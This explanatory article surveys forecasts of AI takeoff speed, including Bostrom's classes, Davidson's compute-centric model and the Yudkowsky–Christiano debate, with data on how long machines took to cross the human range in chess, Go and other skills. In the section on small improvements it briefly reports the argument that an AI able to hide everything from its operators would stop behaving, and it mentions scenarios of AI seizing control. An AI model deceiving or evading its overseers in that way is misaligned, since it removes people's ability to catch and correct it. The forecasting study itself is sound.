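# Extrapolating AI progress to estimate the gap between weak and strong systems

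## What the gap between weak and strong AI means

The gap between weak and strong AI is a length of time. It opens when somebody first builds an AI system with broad but limited ability, and it closes when somebody first builds one that can do every kind of intellectual work, or do it far better than the best people can. Writers on the subject usually call the crossing, or the last stretch of it, *takeoff*. Its length matters because the weaker systems are what everyone has to learn from. A crossing of twenty years leaves governments, companies and safety researchers time to watch such systems go wrong and to adjust; a crossing of three months leaves them very little. (The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for something else, the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. The debate over takeoff does not depend on it.)

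Forecasting the gap between weak and strong AI is different from forecasting when either will arrive. One person may expect the weak system in 2028 and the strong one in 2050, while another expects them in 2045 and 2046. The first person expects weak AI sooner, but predicts a gap of 22 years rather than one. Forecasters call the question of dates *timelines*, and some separate it from takeoff. For example, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, models only timelines. It covers the years until AI can automate coding or AI research, but not the time from then to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

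An early date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) can be evidence for a short gap between weak and strong AI, but only if some mechanism links the two. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, simulated the development of AGI, defined in that report as AI that can do roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In the simulations where AGI was easy to build, it tended to come early and the gap tended to be short, partly because developers were still using a small share of the world's chips and could quickly use more.

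### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The argument gives a mechanism but no timescale, so the explosion would be slow if every redesign needed ten years of experiments.

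The debate over how long the gap would last took shape in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued about it on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected a fast and local jump, in which one project's system would pull away from everything else over weeks or hours. He thought a few deep insights about how to build minds might produce large gains, and that a system improving its own design would use each gain to make the next. Hanson also thought that machine intelligence could speed up growth enormously, but across the whole economy. He expected capable systems to come from many small pieces of knowledge, which firms trade and copy, so no single system would get far ahead. The two disagreed about how concentrated the gains would be at least as much as about speed, and later writers have sometimes confused the two questions.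 Yudkowsky restated the case for speed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued against it in *Takeoff speeds*. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a small research group, cites those two essays as its examples of the fast and slow positions.

The best-known classes of AI takeoff speed come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines takeoff as the period between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. People now tend to say "fast" for anything that takes months or less and "slow" for anything that takes many years, so much of what is now called a fast takeoff would have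 been moderate for Bostrom. Few scenarios now under discussion would be slow by Bostrom's definition, since even the more gradual ones take years and not centuries, according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk.

Bostrom also offered a small formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The numerator, optimization power, is the effort that goes into improving the system, and the denominator, recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. While people supply the effort, it grows only as fast as budgets and staff do. Once the system supplies most of it, the effort grows with intelligence itself, and the shape of growth then depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is linear. This ratio is a useful way to state the disagreement,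 but it can't settle anything by itself because neither quantity has a unit. In much of the later work, researchers try to find substitutes that do.

### Where the gap starts and where it ends

Putting a number on the gap requires defining which systems count as weak and strong, and the main forecasts do this quite differently.

On Metaculus, a site that pools the forecasts of its users, the relevant question is *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, by casens (2021). The weak end is a checklist. A system must

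- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person;
- score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from fewer than 100 hours of play.

The strong end is an AI that can do anything humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, or can learn to within seven days. This includes professional sport and preparing food, though the AI may design robots to do them. The gap therefore includes a large robotics problem, which most other definitions leave out. The checklist is easy to judge, but the measured gap may not begin until someone runs its odd set of tests, which could be long after the ability exists.

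Davidson defines the weak and strong systems by the share of cognitive tasks they could readily automate, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The share is 20% for the weak system and 100% for the strong one. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, so even a plumber's work includes some. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they tried. "Automate" also requires enough chips to run as many copies of the system as the work needs. Davidson concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A threshold of 5% might reflect a single success such as driverless cars, and at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. World output is around $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so the 20% threshold corresponds to about $10 trillion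 a year.

This gap ends about where Bostrom's begins. Davidson chose the earlier stretch because he believes people disagree more about how long AI will be hugely useful but still short of human level.

The AI Futures Project ranks AI systems by five levels of capability. The lowest is the automated coder, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the top human researcher in "research taste", the judgement of which experiments to run and what to learn from them, and so makes human researchers unnecessary. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher. The fourth is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI, for "top-human-expert-dominating"), and the fifth is artificial superintelligence.

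The project defines its highest rungs by the spread of ability among people. A superintelligence is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which uses an earlier version of the ladder, measures the distance between researchers on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth ten times the median researcher's, doubling that distance means squaring the ratio, so a superintelligent researcher's work would be worth a hundred times the best human's. The earlier ladder also had a more demanding first rung, the "superhuman coder". A company had to be able to run thirty times as many of these agents as it had researchers, using 5% of its computing budget, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. Gaps measured on the two versions therefore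 have different starting points. By its makers' account, the newer model also translates skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly, which makes its top rungs less precise than their definitions suggest.

| Source | Weak end | Strong end | Work that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Passes a checklist of four tests | Matches the best humans at any task | Mental and physical |
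| Davidson | Could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | Could readily automate 100% | Cognitive |
| AI Futures Project | Replaces a company's coding staff | Far exceeds the best humans | AI research first, then all cognitive work |
| Bostrom | Human-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence | Intellectual |

Two estimates of the gap can differ without any disagreement about AI progress, because they start and end at different capability levels. Davidson measured two gaps in one set of simulations, both running from AI that can automate 20% of tasks to AI that can automate 100%. The median was 2.9 years for tasks across the whole economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. The research gap is longer because the simulations allow for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than the average job. In that case, AI reaches 20% of research tasks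 sooner, while it is still doing little to speed up progress, so the gap includes those slow early years. For the gap from AGI to superintelligence, which starts and ends at higher capability levels, Davidson's best guess is less than a year.

### Abilities and their effects

These definitions concern what AI can do, or could do if people used it wherever it was profitable. Its effects on the world may grow at a different pace. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a forum post on the same research, Davidson distinguishes *capabilities takeoff*, how quickly AI's abilities improve around AGI, from *impact takeoff*, how quickly AI's effect on some part of the world grows. Bottlenecks and deployment decisions affect impact takeoff much more than capabilities takeoff.

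*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the authors checked, divides the process further into three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. People then build it into products and workflows, and after that productivity, jobs or the balance of power begin to shift. The last stage can take decades to arrive. American manufacturing as a whole saw the productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the old delays may be a poor guide. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

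Some well-known definitions of takeoff nevertheless rest on economic output. Christiano, for example, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth on record. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson dislikes the term for this reason. "Slow" here means gradual, with no single insight that lifts AI from far below human level to human level at once. A gradual takeoff can still be over quickly, because early systems speed up research a little and later ones do most of it, so the last stages take much less time than the first.

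The economic sense of *takeoff* also has critics. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that growth is an overrated measure, in part because AI systems might take control from humans before growth accelerates. Davidson considered measuring the gap from 5% annual growth to 30%, but preferred to measure it by tasks because abilities might grow explosively while output barely moved. His preference seems right for a gap between two levels of ability, and it means that flat growth figures are weak evidence that AI has not begun to cross the gap.

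### The units of measurement

*Effective compute* is the amount of computation used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If new algorithms need a tenth as much computation to get the same result, the same chips supply ten times the effective compute. Researchers measure the gap between weak and strong systems in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute. They can then estimate how long it will take to close by dividing it by the yearly rate of progress. At half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of three orders of magnitude would take six years to close. This measure assumes that better algorithms only reduce the computation needed to reach abilities that older algorithms would also have reached with enough computation. It can't account for an invention that makes wholly new abilities possible.

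A model's *time horizon* measures its ability by the length of the tasks it can finish. METR measures task length by how long skilled people need, and defines the horizon as the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a professional four hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, and it does not mean that people can leave the model unsupervised for that long.

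Models soon reach the top of any one benchmark, or standard test, after which scores on it no longer distinguish them. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, addresses this by combining results from many overlapping benchmarks. It estimates the difficulty of the tests together with the ability of the models, so that old and new systems share one scale. Its points have meaning only on that scale, and a ten-point rise does not correspond to any fixed share of human work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal version called the AECI.

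The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI advances because AI is helping. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it for software alone, with computing power held roughly fixed. At a multiplier of five, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. The multiplier is smaller than the *labour uplift*, which is how many times faster the researchers themselves work, because experiments still take time to run and somebody still has to choose them. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster but software progress as a whole only five times faster.

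## The extrapolation argument and its assumptions

Dividing the distance between a weak system and a strong one by the yearly rate of progress gives the length of the gap only if that rate stays the same. People who expect a short crossing think it will rise along the way, because the weak system will help with AI research. Written out, their argument has five premises:

- Capability lies on one scale, so one system can be ahead of another by a definite amount.
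- Forecasters can place both the weak system and the strong one on that scale.
- Without AI's help, progress along the scale would continue at its past rate.
- AI's help raises that rate.
- No limit gets in the way before the strong system arrives.

Without the claim about AI's help, this is ordinary trend extrapolation, which can give a gap of any length.

People disagree about whether a single scale exists. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online debate about takeoff, Christiano asked whether one could measure how fast human researchers improve their AI systems. Yudkowsky thought one obviously could not, and asked what the graph's vertical axis would be. Christiano suggested two measures. The first was how fast the computation needed for a task falls, since researchers can usually do a task first with a lot of computation and later with less. The second was the quality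 of the output in some field, or even the revenue from it, at a fixed level of spending. Yudkowsky agreed that the first would be nice to measure, but doubted that it was relevant to anything important.

Even on a good scale, it may be hard to say where the strong system lies. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the same dispute, reports an exchange about OpenAI's GPT series of language models. On a standard test of how well a model predicts text, the series had mostly continued an existing trend. The essayist Gwern replied that nobody could have told beforehand from the trend that a model scoring 0.95 would be a toy, one scoring 0.90 largely useless and one scoring 0.80 useful (lower is better). Yudkowsky added that forecasters could find the abrupt changes on the smooth curves if they had watched AI develop on a few other planets.

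Christiano answered that he would happily predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark, and that a critic who rejects all of these should propose something else. This is a fair challenge, but how much a measure helps depends on how the strong system is defined. It helps most when the definition uses the same units, such as Davidson's share of cognitive tasks, and least when the definition is "far better than the best humans at everything", because nobody knows what such a system would score on any scale.

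The past rate is also an uncertain guide to future progress. AI has improved while spending and staff grew quickly, and Astral Codex Ten points to research suggesting that a constant rate of scientific discovery usually takes an exponentially growing number of researchers. If growth in spending and staff slows, AI progress may slow too. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, suggests on the blog Planned Obsolescence that many sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly at most, and perhaps only to keep it from stagnating. Researchers already use AI, so recent trends include whatever it contributes, and a forecast that adds AI's help to those trends risks counting it twice.

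### Turning distance into time

Suppose the premises hold. Let *D* be the distance from the weak system to the strong one, in years of progress at the old rate, so that *D* = 10 means ten years of work for researchers without AI's help. Let *s*(*x*) be the progress multiplier once AI has covered *x* of those years. Cotra describes takeoff in the same unit, as the years of progress at the old human pace that a field makes in each calendar year, though she applies it to physical technologies such as batteries and robots. The length of the gap, *T*, is then

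*T* = ∫ d*x* / *s*(*x*), taken from *x* = 0 to *x* = *D*

In words, cut the distance into many short pieces, divide each piece by the speed at which AI is advancing when it gets there, and add up the results. The answer depends heavily on how the multiplier behaves:

| Progress multiplier | Gap if *D* = 10 | Gap if *D* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 10 years | 30 years |
| Stays at 2 | 5 years | 15 years |
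| Starts at 1, doubles with every 3 years of progress | 3.9 years | 4.3 years |
| The same, but never exceeds 3 | 4.6 years | 11.3 years |

If the multiplier keeps doubling, AI covers the first three years of progress in about 2.2 calendar years, the next three in 1.1, and the next three in just over half a year. Each stretch takes half as long as the one before, so the total stays below 4.33 calendar years, even for a distance of a thousand years of progress. A forecaster who estimated the distance at 10 years of progress when it was 30 would be wrong about the gap by only five months.

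With the cap, the multiplier reaches 3 after 2.9 calendar years, when AI has made 4.8 years of progress. After that, each further ten years of progress takes 3.3 calendar years. The same mistake about distance now makes the time estimate wrong by almost seven years.

So the distance matters a great deal if acceleration stops early, but hardly at all if acceleration has no limit. In the unlimited case, the gap depends mainly on how soon AI's help builds up. If the multiplier doubled with every six years of progress instead of every three, the two gaps would be 5.9 and 8.4 years. These doubling rates are only examples, but they suggest that a researcher with limited time should spend less of it on how far away superintelligence is and more on how fast the multiplier rises at first and where it stops. The multiplier could also fall, if each new idea is harder to find than the last and AI's help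 can't make up the difference.

### Why the multiplier might rise

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes questioning the inventor Ray Kurzweil about his extrapolation of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Kurzweil had continued the same trend past the point where a $1,000 computer matches a human brain, to the point where it is a billion times as powerful. But human beings did the research behind the historical part of the trend. Yudkowsky asked whether chip designers who thought a million times as fast as a person, and so did a year of thinking in 31 seconds, would still need eighteen months for each doubling. Dividing eighteen months by a million gives 47 seconds. That isn't realistic, since factories and experiments would not speed up to match, but it's hard to see why each doubling would still take eighteen months.

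Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a fast takeoff, does not trust trend extrapolation. He calls attempts to predict AI's arrival by graphing Moore's law "entirely pointless", because better algorithms keep changing how much intelligence a given amount of hardware can produce. He would rather model the causes of progress. The central quantity in his model is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further improvement an AI gets by using its improved abilities to make better AI.

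He illustrates feedback of this kind with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. The team drew out a control rod in steps, and after each step the neutron level rose and then levelled off, until *k* passed 1. At a *k* of 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Someone extrapolating from only the earlier readings would have expected another plateau.

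The timing of the feedback mattered as well as its strength. About 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, and the reaction depended on them to keep growing. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction for AI. A system that improves by rewriting its software can use its gains at once to improve further, while one that needs new chip factories has to wait for them.

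He sets out three possibilities:

- With *k* below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computation, and millions of copies of a great scientist achieve only a little more than one.
- With *k* slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually, across the whole economy. This is roughly Hanson's view, and it still ends with world output doubling in somewhere between a month and a year.
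- With *k* far above 1 and quick reinvestment, a single system could go from its first sustained improvements to superintelligence before anything outside it has changed much.

Yudkowsky favours the third, largely because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution did not seem to need exponentially more effort for each improvement in the brain. Natural selection was also blind and did not become more intelligent over time. If a steady, unintelligent process could produce these improvements, he argues, then researchers who become more intelligent with every step should make progress at an accelerating rate. On this view, any particular self-improving mind would either get stuck early or go on to become far more intelligent.

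This is a reason to take a steep rise seriously, but a weak basis for a numerical estimate. By his own account, the fossil evidence is hard to quantify, and the problem's difficulty for evolution almost certainly differs from its difficulty for engineers. The argument counts against the claim that better minds *always* need exponentially more hardware, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'.

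Astral Codex Ten doubts that the reactor is a good model, because nothing in AI corresponds to neutron decay. An AI that can make one lasting improvement to itself, and then another, is already "critical" in a sense, but it is unclear how long each improvement would take. A person who could edit his own brain might need a year to find a change worth one IQ point. The second point might take longer, because he has used up the easiest idea, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. In the formula, the multiplier may climb from 1 without crossing any threshold, and how fast it climbs depends on which effect is larger.

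### Whether weaker systems transform the world first

Christiano also expects AI that improves AI to bring runaway growth, but in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* he disagrees about what happens beforehand. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which will already be transforming the world. He reasons that if it is worth raising a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform it, since the owner would get six months of enormous profits. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

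His test is whether world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, and likewise an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, checked how often world output had doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. This seems to have happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, at some point in the six thousand years before that. A failure would therefore be very unusual, though estimates of output that far back are rough.

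The test can also give the wrong answer. As *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues, AI could progress gradually and still have little effect on total output until it is close to transforming the economy. Suppose AI's output grows tenfold every year without jumps, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. The first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI makes up about 11% of the total, and over the four years before that the world economy has grown by only about a quarter. This would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. If AI's output merely tripled every year, it would count as slow. The result depends on how quickly AI's share of the economy grows, even when AI's output grows smoothly.

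Yudkowsky expects the test to fail for a different reason. He thinks governments and other institutions will keep weaker AI from having much economic effect. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes years. In his main scenario, growth stays at around 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone. He suggests that the company responsible could perhaps have built a true self-driving car with the same technology, but that regulators would not have approved it in time.

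### Small improvements and large effects

Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that a slightly worse AI need not have only slightly smaller effects. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights might have far less than 95% of the final system's effect. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The world outside the AI has thresholds too. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has a strong reason to behave, because they might still catch it. That reason disappears once it can hide everything, so a small gain in skill could completely change its behaviour.

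His favourite example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships. Humans and chimpanzees are about seven million years apart, a short time compared with the some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about one year, although Astral Codex Ten rightly calls this a very forced comparison.

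Christiano replies that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees good at science or technology. Simple changes that would have made them much better at it could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early, while the systems are still weak. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still proves something about what is possible: a fairly small change to a brain can add a great many abilities at once, and AI developers might come across a change like that. Both points seem right. The example shows that a jump can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often one happens when thousands of people are looking for it. (How narrow the human range is on a scale of machine ability is a separate question, and single skills such as chess give better evidence on it.)

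Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree similarly about self-improvement. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky does not deny this order, but says it doesn't settle how far apart the two will be. The mediocre system might come only a month before the great one, or even an hour. He notes that neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are very close but produce completely different results.

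Christiano's best answer in the debate seems to be that AI should overtake human researchers at about the point where it improves AI as fast as they do. He argues that it would be strange if this happened only once AI could double its own ability in ten seconds, rather than earlier, when doubling took a year. If one system could undergo an intelligence explosion in a day, an earlier system could have undergone one in a month, so the explosion would have happened with the earlier system.

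This works only if somebody has already built the earlier system and used it for AI research. Yudkowsky thinks they might not have, because important inventions often come from places where few people were investing. The Wright brothers' aircraft accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the first atomic pile for a tiny part of all military research. The decisive AI might be a strange prototype at the edge of a huge industry. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was far better than earlier programs, and Yudkowsky treats it as a jump of this kind. Christiano attributes the jump to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the earlier records. He expects far fewer such jumps in an industry that invests trillions of dollars, where people have already tried the easy improvements.

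Each also described conditions under which he would be wrong. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then one day became willing. Yudkowsky could imagine AGI coming from the most crowded part of the industry, although he thought technology had more typically advanced through less crowded areas. The boom in AI investment since 2021 has made the field more like the crowded one Christiano described, but it does not rule out AGI coming from a neglected method.

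Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a test. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicts strange events at the end and nothing unusual beforehand, so almost any history fits it. They eventually bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought a little more likely than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. This slightly favors Yudkowsky's view, but their odds were close, and nobody has worked out how the olympiad result bears on the length of the gap.

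Yudkowsky and Christiano may disagree less about that length than the words "slow" and "fast" suggest. In their discussion, Christiano raises the possibility that AI doubles the speed of all AI research, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. Six months at double speed produces a year of progress at the old rate, and so does three months at four times the speed. The multiplier therefore doubles with every year's worth of progress at the old rate. If the pattern continues, the intervals add up to twelve months, so AI crosses any gap in capability within a year of first doubling the pace of research.

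The main practical difference is in the period before that first doubling. If Christiano is right, the multiplier should spend some time at 1.1, then 1.5, then 2, and people who measure it will see it rise. Yudkowsky's view allows for that, but it also allows the multiplier to stay near 1 until very shortly before the end.

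## How long machines took to pass through the human range in single skills

If the weak system is about as able as an ordinary person and the strong one surpasses every expert, the gap is the time AI needs to pass through the range of human ability. Yudkowsky thinks this range is very narrow. In lectures he drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein bunched together near the left end, with a long empty stretch to their right. He wrote in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein may have had only a few minor genetic advantages.

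In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander illustrates how quickly AI might pass through the human range. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day.

This follows only if a small difference between two brains also takes engineers little work to bridge. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that it may not. Each generation adds harmful mutations that natural selection has to keep removing, so people would differ in ability even if the human brain were extremely hard to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, even though adding a random part doesn't make it better. The human range also looks wide when measured by results instead of anatomy. In one Putnam mathematics competition, about a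 third of the entrants scored zero, while another entrant scored 100.

### Six crossings

Researchers at AI Impacts tried to settle the matter by looking at skills in which machines had already caught up with people.

| Skill | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rating of about 800, a beginner's (1957) | Rating above the best human's (2006) | About 49 years |
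| Go | Better than a beginner (by 1987) | Better than the top-ranked player (2017) | Over 30 years |
| Draughts | Easily beats novices (about 1956) | Level with the world champion (1994) | About 38 years |
| StarCraft | Beats somebody who has just learned (1998) | Beats a strong professional (2018) | About 21 years |
| Labelling images (ImageNet) | Better than untrained people (2012) | Better than a trained person (2015) | 3 years |
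| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below specialists (1996) | Level with specialists or slightly better (2016) | About 20 years |

Chess has the best data, though its starting point is shaky. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the crossing in 1957, using a rating from a graph whose sources nobody could trace. The 1957 program seems to have been the first that could play a complete game, so chess programs spent almost no time below the human range. AI Impacts ends the crossing 49 years later, in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902 and the best human stood at 2851. Many people would end it after forty years, in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the better player.

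The end points are less clear in draughts and StarCraft. The draughts program Chinook became champion after six drawn games because its opponent, Marion Tinsley, withdrew with cancer. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, this shows that Chinook was close to the best player, but it never beat Tinsley. For StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends its timeline at DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat a player ranked about 13th on that year's championship circuit. Many observers thought AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person, and *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) mostly agrees.

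ImageNet is the only one of these skills in which machines crossed the human range quickly, and its human range is unusual. The task is to say what an image shows, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the untrained level on a test of five people, the researchers and a few friends, whose median score was 81%. The upper level comes from one annotator who had studied the categories and got 5.1% wrong. Chess ratings include gifted people who have trained for ten years, but hardly anybody practises labelling images, so nobody knows how well such a person could do on ImageNet.

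The work on diabetic eye disease covers only the top of the human range. On average, fourteen specialists caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The first program, in 1996, caught 88.4% and cleared 83.5%, so it was already more sensitive than the specialists but raised more false alarms. Google's 2016 system reached 97.5% and 93.4%. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* describes this as about ten years of progress, but the two systems are twenty years apart.

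Other researchers have found that machines passed through the human range slowly in some skills and quickly in others. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* estimates that machines took 18 years to go from better than average to unbeatable at limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker. It estimates that they took four years to go from twice the human error rate to half of it on ImageNet.

These cases are strong evidence against the idea that machines cross the human range in a day, but they are a biased sample. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like filling out spreadsheets. AI Impacts has not studied arithmetic, for instance, where machines presumably crossed the human range very quickly.

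### Decades or months

Alexander once used Go as an example of sudden progress, in which machines, on his account, crossed the human range in six months. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one.

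Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, measures from beginners instead of professionals and finds that the crossing took more than thirty years. Both accounts are accurate, because programs spent decades improving through the amateur ranks, mostly unnoticed outside the game, before AlphaGo made a large leap over the last part of the range.

The better account to use depends on what the weak system can do. An AI that is as good at research as a new student has most of the human range left to cover, while one that already does a professional's work has only the top part left. To cover that top part, machines took months in Go and about twenty years in diagnosing eye disease. AI Impacts estimates that they took two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating the best champion.

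Human brains are so similar that their wide range of skill remains strange. Alexander considers several explanations, which have different consequences for general intelligence. One is that chess makes poor use of the brain. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. If people play chess in this roundabout way, the range might be wide in chess but narrow in whatever brains do naturally. Driving seems to be a counterexample. It depends on seeing and moving, which brains do naturally, yet when Alexander wrote, driverless cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

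Another explanation is that a machine is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its average performance stays within the human range for years. Alexander finds it surprising that this should happen so often.

He also considers the possibility that Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong, and that the distance from an average person to Einstein is as large as that from a mouse to an average person. If so, steady progress would take a long time to cross the human range in science or politics, as it did in chess. But evolution would then have covered a huge distance in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design works. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger. A wide human range is therefore weaker evidence for a long gap than it first appears.

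### Jumps in other technologies

A sudden jump can follow decades of gradual progress. To find out how common such jumps are, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) examines 38 technological trends, including bridge length, explosive power and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures each jump by how many years early it came, given the previous rate of progress. Suppose a record has been rising by two units a year, then rises by 200 units in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the new record came 95 years early.

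The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress, 39 of them of at least a hundred. Many of these came from sparse or erratic data, where almost any new point would look surprising. Only ten events clearly broke with an established trend by a century or more, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends. Since the researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, a third is a rough upper limit on the share of technology trends with such jumps. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

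Some of the ten had gradual causes. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly the whole distance. When they could, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. AI could show the same pattern if a system is of little use for a job until it can do every part of it. Nuclear weapons were a more fundamental break, and depended on new physics and an enormous budget. Over a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT to twice its power, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

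A jump can also be the start of a faster trend. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but rose by 5.7 degrees a year after a new type of material produced a jump in 1987. A lasting change of that kind would matter more than the jump for the gap between weak and strong AI.

Neither of the AI trends in the study, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition up to 2012, contained a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. This is only partly reassuring, because if the gap between the weak and strong systems is ten years of progress at that rate, AI could cross half of it overnight and the study's method would not count it as a jump.

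### Recent crossings by general models

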